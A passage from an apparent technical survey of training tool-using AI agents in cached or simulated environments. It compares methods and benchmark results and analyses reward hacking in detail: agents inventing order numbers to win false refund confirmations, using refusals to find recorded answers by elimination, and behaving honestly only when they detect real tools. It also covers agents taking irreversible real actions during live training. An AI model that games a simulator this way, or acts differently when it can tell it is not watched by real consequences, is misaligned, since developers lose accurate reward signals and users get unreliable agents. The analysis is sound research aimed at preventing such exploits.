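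*Firefly* counted these outcomes over 124,765 calls in 16 evaluations on the test tasks, covering the untrained model and 15 stages of training:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Exact match, stored response | 33.1% |
| Stored response selected by the model | 18.4% |
| New response generated from similar recordings | 13.8% |
| Refused with an error | 34.7% |

Excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses were exact copies of real ones. *Firefly* reports that 34 of the 5,270 generated responses in JSON format could not be parsed. This checks their format, but *Firefly* does not compare the generated responses with what the real tools would have returned.

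Identifiers would be a hard case for this kind of lookup. The order numbers 4417 and 4471 are almost identical as text, but one may belong to the customer while the other may not exist. If the model treated the difference as minor, it would use the recorded confirmation of the real order to confirm the nonexistent one.

### Why refusal is a hard form of pessimism

Refusing unrecorded calls can guarantee that the simulator never overrates a policy. The transfer gap is the average total of the one-step errors G, and a correct replay has a G of 0. For a refused call, G compares the error message with the real response. If an error never leaves the agent better off than the real response would, G is at most 0 there too. A simulator that only replays correctly or refuses then satisfies

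$$J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This is the kind of lower bound MOPO gets from a penalty, but it doesn't need an error estimate *u* or a weight λ. In the refund example, if the cache refuses invented order numbers, guessing earns a reward of 0, as it does with the real tool.

A refusal is a hard form of pessimism because it withholds the response instead of deducting reward for using it. It is still milder than MOReL's penalty because the agent can correct its arguments and try again, whereas MOReL ends the rollout.

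*Firefly* only partly meets these conditions. Its generated responses may be wrong, and the model may wrongly judge that two calls mean the same thing. The assumption about errors can also fail. If a real call would delete a file the agent needs, returning an error instead prevents the damage and makes a reckless policy look better than it is. *Firefly* largely avoids this case by excluding stateful tools, but an error can also help the agent by revealing that it asked the wrong question.

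### Results of training in the cache

*Firefly* trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps with group-relative advantages and a reward of 0 or 1. The table gives success rates before and after training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Firefly*'s own test set | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 18.9% | 20.4% |
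| MCP-Atlas | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| MCPMark, file system | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| MCPMark, database (easy) | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| MCPMark, database (standard) | 9.5% | 13.3% |

On *Firefly*'s own test set, the trained model came close to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 42.2%. But that test uses the same cache as training, so it measures J_sim. The other benchmarks are better evidence because they have their own tools, and MCPMark's run on real servers. MCPMark has only 127 tasks, however, and *Firefly* gives no confidence intervals.

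These results don't isolate the effect of the cache, because no comparison model was trained on the same tasks without it. Much of the improvement comes from the tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct solutions to the training tasks raised success on *Firefly*'s test set to 38.5%, only 3 points below the score reached with reinforcement learning.

*Firefly* also compares its gains with published results for Toucan, a dataset of recorded interactions with real servers. Training on *Firefly* raised the τ²-bench average by 10.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 6.0 points for three models trained on Toucan. The starting models and tasks also differ, so this comparison cannot settle the question either.

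*Firefly* also tested whether the policy had adapted to the particular model behind the cache. That model, Qwen3-30B, resolved inexact calls and graded answers that did not exactly match the reference. *Firefly* re-evaluated all 15 training stages with other models in both roles. Between the first and last stages, success rose by 9.4 points with Qwen3-30B and by 8.7 with both the larger Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit Qwen3-30B, the gain should have shrunk much more with the other models. All three evaluations used the same recordings and the same rule for refusals, so they would not reveal whether the policy exploits the cache itself.

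Building the dataset took 23.5 billion tokens and cost about $47,000, or roughly $9 per accepted task. After that, training needs no live calls.

### Valid calls that nobody recorded

A simulator that relies on a cache can refuse a correct call because the model that explored the tools to fill the cache never made that call. *Firefly* covers every tool its policy used, in that its search always found a recorded call similar enough to pass to the language model. This doesn't mean it covers every argument a policy might choose, and the language model still refused more than a third of all calls.

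Longer routes are also less likely to be fully cached. If each call on a valid alternative route has an independent 90% chance of being in the cache, a route of three calls, the average length in *Firefly*, is fully cached 73% of the time, and a route of ten calls only 35%. Training would therefore favour the exploring model's way of solving a task even where another works equally well with real tools.

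To assess this risk, *Firefly* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare every evaluation call with the recordings. In successful attempts, 13.8% of calls had major deviations and another 10.4% had minor ones, from which the paper concludes that alternative paths can succeed. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls had major deviations, which the paper takes as a sign that refusals mostly affect calls that really are wrong.

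The figures do not fully support either conclusion. An agent may make an unrecorded call, receive an error and then succeed with the recorded call, in which case the deviation contributed nothing to the success. If the cache rejects a valid call because it was not recorded, and the attempt fails as a result, that call counts as a major deviation in a failed attempt, just as a wrong call would.

*Firefly* adds that deviation and failure are related in the same way for the untrained model, so training did not create the relation. But the untrained model faced the same refusals. Sending a sample of refused calls to the live servers would show how many were valid.

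### Errors that reveal the reference path

Refusals can also make simulator exploitation possible, because they reveal which responses were recorded. Suppose a task asks for the weather in Springfield, and the cache covers only the correct one of four towns with that name. The cache returns an error for the other three, so an agent that tries towns at random until it gets a forecast always finds the right one. The real tool returns a forecast for all four, so the same agent stops at its first try and is right 25% of the time. The transfer gap is 0.75.

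Such a trick works only when a question is ambiguous. In *Firefly*, human annotators examined 50 tasks that had passed the automatic check and found exactly one defensible answer in 82% of them. The remaining 18% may give an agent reason to guess. The annotators also found that tool outputs fully supported the recorded answer in only 80% of the tasks, so grading errors remain even though the answers come from real responses.

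*Firefly* tested for a different leak, in which a badly wrong call still gets the right response. This could happen because, when several recordings are similar to a call, the search ranks those from the task's own reference solution first to keep responses consistent with the expected answer. In successful attempts, 75.8% of calls matched the reference calls exactly, while major deviations dominated the failed attempts. *Firefly* argues that a leak would have produced the opposite pattern, with badly wrong calls leading to success.

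This is reasonable evidence that the cache does not return answers to unrelated calls. It does not rule out trial and error, because an agent that finds the reference call by elimination also produces an exact match. A more direct test would check how often success follows a refused call and whether this becomes more common during training.

### Outdated recordings

Cached responses also stay as they were when recorded. This can help in training, because a question about a share price keeps the same correct answer. But *Firefly* explored its tools over many sessions, so two calls in one rollout could receive responses recorded at different times. Ranking the task's own recordings first reduces this risk, though calls outside the reference solution could still receive responses from another time.

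After training, the real tool may change its parameters, response format or data. The policy then fails on calls that worked in the cache, although it has not exploited anything. Each reference answer comes from a particular recorded response, so developers who refresh the recordings have to do more than repeat the calls. If a response changes, they also have to update the answer and check that the question still makes sense.

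An agent trained with a frozen cache can also learn not to check again. If a second request for a price or a delivery status always returns the first answer, repeating the request only uses up a turn. With the real tool, the price or status may have changed by the second request, and the agent may need the newer answer.

### A trained simulator for everything else

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate a response where *Firefly* would return an error. Their training environment, ToolEnv, contains descriptions of 50,011 tools and handles calls with three components. Rules reject calls to tools that do not exist and calls with missing or badly formatted arguments, and they also add artificial failures, such as network errors. A cache answers calls that match an entry. All other valid calls go to a simulator based on Qwen3-14B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 241,949 pairs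 of requests and responses.

These pairs cover at most 11,955 tools, less than a quarter of the collection, so for most tools the simulator has only a description and what it learned from similar tools. Not all the pairs are direct recordings, because language models helped clean and complete the data, and 10,000 pairs come from work by Li, Inan and colleagues in which a language model plays the tools.

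The rules catch malformed requests, but not a well-formed order number that doesn't exist. The fine-tuned simulator can return a "not found" error, but nothing in its input indicates when this would be correct. Its prompt contains the tool's documentation and the current call's arguments, but none of the earlier conversation, so it cannot reject an order number for being absent from a list the agent has just received.

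ToolEnv also writes the simulator's responses back into the cache to save computation, which can make an accidental error permanent. Suppose the simulator confirms refunds for 10% of invented order numbers. If these responses aren't stored, any given number succeeds in only 10% of attempts, far below the honest procedure's 60%. If they are stored, trying eight different numbers gives a 57% chance of finding one that the simulator confirms, and that number then works every time. If the cache looks up calls by tool and arguments alone, the number also works for every other customer.

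Labelling each entry as recorded or generated would at least let developers measure how much of the reward depends on generated responses. They could then delete or recheck the generated entries that the policy uses most. Yue and colleagues do not report how many calls received a recorded real response.

Their reward offers some protection because it includes a bonus for calling the tools in a reference solution. In the refund example, that solution would include both the order lookup and the refund tool. An agent that skips the lookup but convinces the judge would earn 1.8 out of 2.0 for the rollout. The honest procedure earns 2.0 when it succeeds and at most 0.8 when it fails, so at a 60% success rate it averages at most 1.52. The bonus therefore reduces the exploit's advantage but doesn't remove it. The judge would miss the false confirmation because it is prompted to treat the tool results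 as evidence.

Yue and colleagues tested their agent with the benchmarks' own tools. Reinforcement learning in ToolEnv raised success on ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, from 31.9% to 49.7%. On the 50 tasks from API-Bank, it rose from 20% to 24%, a difference of two tasks. The ToolBench result shows that the training transferred beyond ToolEnv, but perhaps not to real tools, because some of the test responses may also be simulated. The version of ToolBench they used comes from a paper they also cite for modelling tools with language models. They did not train an agent without the cache, the rules or the fine-tuning, so the contribution of each is unknown.

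### A memory of the simulator's own answers

Sometimes no real tool exists to record. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, had a language model invent 15,096 tasks together with the tools for each, about four per task. A second model simulates these tools. To keep its answers consistent, their system, SynthAgent, stores every call and response for a task:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}, \qquad u_i = (\text{tool}_i, \text{arguments}_i)$$

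Before answering a call, the simulator checks whether an equivalent one is already in this memory 𝓜. If so, it repeats the stored answer *y*. Otherwise, it generates an answer and adds it to the memory. With 16 attempts per task and about 10 calls per attempt, the memory holds at most 160 entries, and after training it averaged 30.1. It therefore fits in the simulator's prompt, so SynthAgent needs no separate search.

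A memory shared between attempts removes a source of noise from their comparison. Without it, the same call can return different answers in two attempts, so one may succeed and the other fail through luck, which the group-relative advantage then rewards. The shared memory also prevents an agent from exploiting the simulator by repeating a refused request until it is accepted. Unlike ToolEnv's cache, the memory applies to only one task, so a false answer cannot spread to other tasks.

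But sharing answers between attempts can create errors if a tool has state. One of SynthAgent's example workflows checks the logs, verifies the state of a database and then undoes a faulty update. Suppose one attempt undoes the update and then verifies the database, and the memory stores the answer "healthy". Another attempt verifies the database without undoing the update. If the simulator matches calls only by tool and arguments, as in the formula, this attempt also receives "healthy" and appears to have solved the problem. Including the earlier state-changing calls in the key, as *TVCACHE* does, would prevent this.

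Lyu and colleagues report large improvements on outside benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 38.2% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench when trained only on mathematics and search problems, and in 57.2% when its training also included the simulated tools. They write that the memory makes training much more stable, but they did not train a model without it.

### Simulated screens with and without retrieval

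The most direct test of adding recordings to a simulator used agents that operate websites and phone apps. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to predict the next screen, in text form, after each click or entry. UI-Simulator-F relied on the model's general knowledge, while UI-Simulator-R also received the most similar screen from a small set of recordings (1,647 steps for websites and 683 for phones). The search first compared the agent's previous actions, then the current screen as well.

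The researchers collected example trajectories in each simulator and trained agents to imitate them. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the success rate was 6.28% when the simulator had no recordings and 6.40% when it did, a difference of one task. On the 116 phone tasks of AndroidWorld, the rate rose from 8.6% to 12.9%, or five more tasks. That increase could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 4 points if the two results are treated as independent. The recordings came from the benchmarks' own environments, so the simulator that used them had some prior exposure to the test. Using recordings also raised the estimated cost of a web trajectory from $0.02 to $0.05.

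Human ratings do not explain the pattern. Annotators judged the simulated screens reasonable in 95.2% of web trajectories with recordings and 87.5% without, but success on the web tasks barely changed. Success on the phone tasks rose with recordings, even though the screens were rated no more realistic (87.3% with recordings, 88.8% without).

The agents learned by imitation, so they had no opportunity to search for simulator errors that would increase their reward. The experiment therefore tests whether recordings improve training data, not whether they prevent exploitation. But Wang and colleagues report a failure that a policy trained by reinforcement learning might exploit. When the agent searched for "Byte Blaze" on GitLab, a site for software projects, the simulator ignored the search term and copied the results from the recorded screen. Such a policy could learn that any search returns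 the recorded results and stop choosing its search terms carefully.

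## Mixing real calls and real trajectories into training

A cache has no answer to a call that nobody recorded, and a simulator that fills the gap may make one up. Only the real tool can settle what would have happened, so some developers use real experience for part of the training. They combine it with simulation in four ways:

| Method | What is real | Does it test the current policy? |
|---|---|---|
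| Mixing by call | Some responses within a rollout | Yes |
| Mixing by rollout | Every response in some rollouts | Yes |
| Mixing by phase | Every response in the last part of training | Yes, after the switch |
| Adding recorded trajectories | Complete attempts by an expert or an earlier agent | No |

Recorded trajectories don't test the policy because the real tool never receives the policy's calls. For example, demonstrations of correct refunds can't show that a request with an invented order number would have failed. A cache such as *Firefly*'s differs because it returns recorded responses to the policy's own calls.

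### How much real experience deters an exploit

Suppose an exploit earns 1 in the simulator and 0 with real tools, while honest work earns 0.7 with both. If a share *p* of rollouts uses real tools, the exploit earns 1 − *p* on average, so honest work earns more once *p* exceeds 0.3. In general, honest work wins if

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the exploit's lead in the simulator (here 0.3) and *b* is the lead of honest work with real tools (here 0.7).

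Punishing the exploit when a real tool exposes it lowers the threshold. If the agent loses 1 whenever a real tool contradicts its claim of success, *b* rises to 1.7 and *p* only has to exceed 0.15. The deduction has to apply only to false claims. If it applied to every failed real rollout, honest attempts would incur it 30% of the time, and the threshold would be 0.18.

Milder exploits are harder to remove. A shortcut that always succeeds in simulation and succeeds 60% of the time in reality gives honest work a real lead of only 0.1, so the shortcut pays until real rollouts make up 75% of training. The training objective explains why. Since J_sim is J_real plus the transfer gap *g*, the average reward is

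$$(1-p)\,J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) + p\,J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) + (1-p)\,g(\pi)$$

With *p* at 0.3, the gap keeps 70% of its weight.

These thresholds assume that training follows the average reward. Group-relative training raises them if each group uses only real or only simulated tools, for the same reason that it distorted the average over varied simulators. In large groups, training favours honest work once *p* exceeds 0.36 if half of all attempts use the exploit, or 0.39 if 90% do. Putting real and simulated attempts at the same task into one group keeps the threshold at 0.3, because all rewards are then divided by the same number.

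With mixing by call, one real response can stop an exploit that needs several false ones. If each call is real with probability 0.1, an exploit that needs five simulated calls succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which is already below the 0.7 from honest work.

| Simulated calls the exploit needs | Survival if 10% of calls are real | Share of real calls at which honest work wins |
|---|---|---|
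| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |

For rollouts of ten calls, a 7% share means 0.7 real calls per rollout on average, compared with three when 30% of whole rollouts are real. But the false refund needs only one simulated confirmation, so mixing by call doesn't reduce the number of real calls needed to prevent it. Developers could instead choose which calls to make real. Sending every refund request to the real tool would defeat the exploit even if all the lookups were simulated. Unfortunately, the calls that decide the reward are often the ones that move money or change data.

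### When the policy can tell real from simulated

The calculations also assume that the policy behaves the same way with real and simulated tools, but it may tell them apart by their style, as it may with varied simulators. A policy that exploits the simulator and works honestly with real tools earns (1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, which is 0.91 when *p* is 0.3 and above 0.7 for every *p* below 1. More real rollouts therefore cannot remove this strategy unless they replace the simulator completely.

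Training on mixed groups can even teach the policy to tell simulated responses from real ones. Suppose all eight attempts in a group use the exploit, and two of them run on real tools. The six simulated successes each get an advantage of +0.58, and the two real failures each get −1.73. If the policy can't tell the responses apart, these updates roughly cancel. If it can, they encourage the exploit after simulated responses and discourage it after real ones. The policy has to see a response before it can tell which kind it is, so real rollouts still deter an exploit that has to start with the first call.

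Such a policy may do no harm once deployed, because it treats real tools honestly. But it has learned little about honest work from its simulated rollouts, and its good behaviour depends on cues that can change. If an update changed the format of a real tool's responses, the agent might mistake the tool for the simulator.

Developers can remove some of the cues. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system that first trains agents in simulation and can then continue training them in the benchmark's own environment. It converts observations from both into the same simplified text, so a shopping page, for example, becomes a plain list of products. A shared format does not remove differences in content, such as an invented customer record that is more complete than real ones tend to be.

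Differences in content can also change which behaviour is rewarded. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared an agent trained with simulated web search with one trained with a live search engine. The simulated results were designed to omit details so that the agent would open the pages. Both agents reduced their searches from about 5 to about 3.5 per task. The agent with simulated search increased its page-reading calls from 2.5 to 4.0, while the other reduced them from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information.

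The agent with simulated search did slightly better on the benchmark, scoring 50.3% compared with 45.6% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, so its extra reading was not a harmful exploit. But if developers mixed simulated and real search, the training signals would conflict, and an agent that could tell the two apart might learn a different habit for each.

### Tools that keep state

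Mixing by call also requires tools that can switch between real and simulated responses mid-rollout. This is feasible for a search engine, because one query does not normally affect the answer to the next, but it fails for a tool with state. If the simulator confirms a refund and the next lookup goes to the real database, the lookup will show no refund. An agent that handled the request correctly would then appear to have failed and would be penalized in training.

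Switching from real to simulated is easier. If the real tool issues the refund and the simulator answers the lookup, the simulator can use the confirmation in the history. The simulator still has no access to any part of the database that no response has shown. For tools that change data, developers therefore have two workable options. They can keep each rollout entirely real or entirely simulated, or they can start from a real state and simulate only what follows.

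### Short simulated rollouts from real states

Starting from a real state limits how far simulator errors can build up. The transfer gap is the sum of the one-step errors G, and steps copied from a real recording add nothing to it. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier, five simulated calls are all correct 77% of the time, compared with 60% for ten.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) uses such rollouts to train web agents. The agent starts as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on web recordings from the NNetNav project. The simulator is the much larger GPT-oss-120b, which the researchers fine-tuned on recordings from the same project to describe what each action changes on a page. Each simulated rollout starts at a page drawn at random from the recordings, often mid-task, and lasts at most five steps. A model then judges whether the agent completed the task, and the reward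 is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

Ding and colleagues varied rollout length and found that success was highest when rollouts averaged four to five steps. Shorter rollouts had too few steps to complete a task, and longer ones accumulated errors.

Their tests of the simulator make this plausible. For actions that change only part of a page, 97% of the simulator's descriptions matched the recorded change. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and a judge model rated 12% of the predictions for those actions completely wrong. These rates imply a serious error on about 6% of steps. If errors are independent, 28% of five-step rollouts and 47% of ten-step rollouts would contain at least one. The tests used recorded actions, so the rates could be higher for a policy that has learned to seek out errors.

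*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the robot-training method that HaWMPO later built on, chooses its starting points more deliberately. It trains robot controllers in a simulator that generates video. When a rollout starts at the beginning of a task, the simulator has to generate a long approach before the robot reaches the object, and small errors along the way may make a failed grasp look like a success. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy typically fails. The simulator receives the first frame of the recording and the four frames just before that point. To limit the effort, the researchers choose one such point per task rather than one per recording.

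Without these starting points, average success on two sets of tasks from the LIBERO robot benchmark fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. The drop was modest and similar in both sets, at 2.6 and 3.0 points, but this evidence comes from robotics. Short rollouts also give each step more weight in training, because WoVR's training formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length.

For the support agent, a recorded starting point might be the moment after a real order lookup. The simulator could then check the refund against a real list of orders. But the exploit is to skip the lookup, and a rollout that starts after the lookup never gives the agent that choice, so it neither rewards the exploit nor teaches the agent to look up the order. Some rollouts still have to start at the beginning, where the simulator has the fewest facts.

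### Demonstrations among the simulated rollouts

In their main runs, Ding and colleagues also randomly replace half of the simulated rollouts with complete, recorded expert trajectories from the NNetNav data. The table gives success rates on WebArena, which runs on copies of websites, and on WebVoyager, which uses live ones. WebRL is an earlier method that learns from an agent's recorded exploration of web environments.

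| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |

Ding and colleagues then varied the share of expert trajectories. Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the supervised baseline. Agents trained with about 40% expert trajectories did substantially better than the baseline, and adding more brought diminishing returns. The researchers conclude that real data stabilises training and corrects the simulator's biases.

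Imitation could produce the same pattern, because the expert trajectories add skilled behaviour and real responses at the same time. Training on the same trajectories without simulated rollouts would help to separate the two effects, as would mixing in real attempts by the current policy, including its failures. Pure imitation is a less obvious explanation because the agent had already learned from the NNetNav data before this training began, but repeating demonstrations can still keep a policy from drifting away from them.

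The way training uses the demonstrations also suggests that they don't act as a check on exploits. DynaWeb places expert and simulated trajectories in the same group. Suppose a group contains four demonstrations, each counted as a success, and four simulated attempts, of which two succeed through an exploit and two fail without one. The group has six successes and two failures, so each exploit gets an advantage of +0.58, compared with +1 if the demonstrations were left out. The demonstrations weaken the reward for exploiting but don't reverse it, whereas in real rollouts the exploits would have failed. For the same reason, the 40% in DynaWeb doesn't measure the threshold *p*.

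The quality of the simulator also mattered. Ding and colleagues repeated the training with the original GPT-oss-120b, prompted to predict pages but not fine-tuned, and changed nothing else. The resulting agent had a 20.9% success rate on WebArena, compared with 31.0% for the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Both runs used the demonstrations, so this difference is the best evidence that imitation doesn't account for the whole gain. On WebVoyager, the agent trained with the prompted simulator reached 28.6%, no better than the starting agent. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 35.4% in this comparison, although the main results list 38.7%.

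Even the full method did not help on every live site. On GitHub, success fell from 14.1% to 11.2%. Ding and colleagues suggest that such sites need longer plans and change too much between steps, conditions in which a short simulated rollout is least informative.

### Simulation first, real tools afterwards

Mixing by phase saves real calls for the end, when the policy already knows the basics. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web research agent, describes testing training strategies in a simulated environment and then doing the final training in the real one. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), the search agent WebSailor-V2 similarly used a simulator for quick experiments on the algorithm and a managed real environment for the final policy. If a simulator is used only to choose between algorithms, the final policy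 cannot learn an exploit directly from it, but the algorithm chosen may be one that is good at exploiting the simulator.

DreamGym continues training the same policy. Its simulator is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. For each action, it retrieves similar past steps, reasons about the outcome, and predicts the next state and the reward. It also writes variations of tasks, favouring those on which the agent succeeds about half the time.

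Chen and colleagues compared three training plans on three benchmarks, using three starting models and two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table shows each plan's success rate, averaged over the six combinations of model and algorithm. "Real" means the benchmark's own program, and a step is one action and the response to it.

| Benchmark | Real only, 80,000 steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
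|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, adding a short phase of training in the real environment improved on simulated training alone by 7 to 8 points. This brought the average above that of fully real training, with one sixteenth as many real steps. The combination did worse than fully real training in three of the 18 individual comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

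The real phase added almost nothing on WebArena-Lite, where the average difference of 0.4 points is equivalent to less than one of the 165 tasks. All the scores there are also low. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% for agents trained in simulation, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

The step counts overstate the saving in real data because they exclude the recordings used to train the simulator. For WebShop, these were 3,600 trajectories, or about 36,000 steps at the paper's estimate of ten steps per trajectory. Developers who don't already have such recordings would need to collect them.

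Chen and colleagues also don't compare each policy's simulated reward with its real reward before and after the switch, so the improvement from the real phase may come from removing exploits, adapting to details of the real environment or additional training.

The paper also guarantees that the improvement in reality is at least the improvement in simulation minus two terms, one for the size of the policy update and one for simulator error. The error term uses the largest error for any state and action. With a discount of 0.9 per step, which roughly suits tasks of ten steps, a 1% error in the simulated responses makes this term 3.6 times the largest reward. A task graded once at the end gives at most one such reward, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

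A late real phase is weak against exploits that the agent already uses in nearly every attempt. Suppose that after simulated training the agent uses an exploit in 99% of attempts, and its honest attempts succeed 70% of the time. If the exploit fails with real tools, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 5% of the time. In every other group all eight attempts fail, which gives no training signal. At ten steps per attempt, 5,000 real steps allow about 62 groups, and three or four of them would contain a success. If the agent used the exploit in 95% of attempts, about 15 would. Starting real rollouts earlier, while the agent still varies its behaviour, would make the same number of real steps more useful.

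### Real and simulated trajectories as training data

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, compared equal numbers of real and simulated trajectories. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their moves in secret and carry them out at the same time. The game's rules engine serves as the real environment. The simulator is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on 320,000 recorded transitions. In this experiment it receives only one player's orders and must predict what the other six will do.

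An existing Diplomacy agent called DipNet played games in both. The researchers kept the games that ended in success, meaning that the player held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. They then trained a second Qwen3-1.7B model to imitate the winning orders and tested it in the engine from 200 starting positions:

| Training games | Success rate | Average change in supply centres |
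|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% | −0.58 |
| 1,000 simulated | 43.0% | −0.62 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated | 53.5% | −0.29 |
| 2,000 simulated | 47.5% | −0.48 |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% | −0.23 |

Adding 1,000 simulated games to 1,000 real ones helped nearly as much as adding 1,000 more real games. Results from the mixture and from 2,000 real games differed by 0.06 supply centres (standard error 0.11). Training on 2,000 simulated games alone was 0.25 centres worse than training on 2,000 real ones (standard error 0.11). *From Word to World* (2025) similarly found that, in the text environment SciWorld, training on 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated trajectories together worked better than training on either set alone.

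These agents learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't test exploitation, but the simulator's optimism did affect which games they imitated. The simulator counted 72.5% of its own games as successful, compared with 62.9% of the games in the engine, so some orders in the simulated set would probably have failed against real opponents.

Ni and colleagues measured this optimism with a related simulator trained on 20,000 transitions. DipNet, which had never trained in the simulator, succeeded in 82.8% of games inside it and 65.0% in the engine, a transfer gap of about 18 points. When the researchers replayed the orders from the simulated games in the engine, the success rate was only 41.2%, partly because a fixed list of orders cannot react to what the other players really do. When they gave the simulator all the players' orders, it was no longer too optimistic, so the false successes came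 mainly from the convenient orders it generated for the other players. A simulated customer may similarly be easier to satisfy than a real one.

When real games are scarce, a simulator's weights can also be used as the starting point for a policy. In the same experiment, a policy that started from the weights of the simulator trained on 320,000 transitions, and then imitated 1,000 real games, succeeded in 59.5% of tests, compared with 53.5% for the mixture of real and simulated games. Each figure comes from 200 tests and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This method adds no simulated successes to the training data, so the policy avoids imitating orders that only appeared to work.

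WoVR compares ways to use a fixed amount of real experience in reinforcement learning. Each method received 2,500 real trajectories per set of LIBERO tasks, and the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. Training directly on real rollouts raised this to 44.6%. An earlier method that used all the trajectories to train a simulator reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. When the starting policy succeeded 88.1% of the time, the differences were smaller, and the three methods reached 89.7%, 92.4% and 96.0%, in the same order.

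Direct training uses each real trajectory for only a few updates, while a simulator trained on it can generate any number of new attempts. When real trajectories are scarce, training the simulator on them may therefore help more than training the policy on them directly. In WoVR, success in simulation kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind, so Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 of the 2,500 real trajectories to update the simulator partway through training.

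### The limits and risks of live calls

Real tools are often too slow to handle the share of calls needed to meet the thresholds. Suppose each training update uses 64 tasks with eight attempts of ten calls each, or 5,120 calls in all, and the provider allows 60 calls a minute. Using real tools for 30% of the rollouts then takes 26 minutes per update, or more than five days over 300 updates. If every exploit needs five false responses, using real tools for 7% of calls would be enough and would take about 30 hours.

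For their comparison on WebArena-Lite, Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, which limited them to four sessions at a time. They had to restart the servers and reset the sites by hand after each pass through the tasks. Providers may also charge for each call. *SearchGym* (2026) lists over $500 in web charges for one search agent trained on the live web.

Real experience can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues report that some real attempts failed to run properly and that WebArena's grader misjudged some tasks. They kept these attempts in the training data for the real-only agents, which may have contributed to those agents' low scores. Live sites also change or stop responding, and Ding and colleagues had to remove WebVoyager tasks whose sites were blocked or unavailable. When a correct call fails because of a network fault, the agent learns to avoid that call, just as it does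 when a simulator wrongly rejects one. Developers can reduce this problem by retrying failed calls or leaving out rollouts in which the service was clearly at fault.

The most serious problem is that real actions have real effects. Ding and colleagues warn that training on live websites can lead to unintended purchases, account changes and form submissions, many of which are irreversible. An agent in training tries many actions because it doesn't yet know which are good. With *p* at 0.3, the same 64 tasks would produce about 154 real rollouts per update, and a support agent might attempt a refund in most of them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in tool-connected training of its most capable models after its agents had reached external systems.

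Where possible, developers can use the real program with a separate database. A copy of the refund tool would reject invented order numbers by the same rules as the original but could not pay anyone, and developers could reset it after every rollout. WebArena already works this way. The copy needs realistic data and must not be able to reach the live service. Such a copy may not exist for tools that belong to somebody else. Developers might then limit live calls to those that only read data, but these calls would not catch an exploit that relies on the simulator falsely confirming an action such as a refund.

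## Repairing and co-training the simulator

Responses from a real tool, or from an isolated copy of it, can also be used to correct the simulator. A correction improves every later simulated rollout, whereas a real rollout helps only the updates that use it. WoVR used part of its real data for this.

Changing the simulator during training doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "co-evolution" for environments that adjust their tasks and rules to the agent's current ability. Whether such changes reduce exploitation depends on what the simulator's own training rewards.

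### Four objectives for a simulator

Let J_φ(π) be the average reward of a policy π in a simulator with weights φ. Training can adjust φ towards one of four goals:

| Objective | What training does |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Raises the probability of the responses the real tool gave |
| Adversarial | Lowers J_φ(π) |
| Difficulty | Moves J_φ(π) towards a target, such as 50% success |
| Shared success | Raises J_φ(π) |

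Only the fidelity objective compares the simulator with the real tool. The others depend on how the policy scores in simulation, so on their own they would not change if the real tool behaved differently.

Suppose the support agent can either look up the order or guess an order number. The simulator confirms a refund for a refundable order with probability *x* and for an invented number with probability *y*, and all its other responses are correct. The real tool has *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Looking up leads to a refundable order 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6*x*, and guessing earns *y*. The table shows where each objective leads if training continues until nothing changes:

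| Simulator's objective | *x* | *y* | Look up | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the real tool | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Lower the reward, no constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the reward, but match recorded refunds of real orders | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hold success at 50% | 0.83 | at most 0.50 | 0.50 | at most 0.50 |
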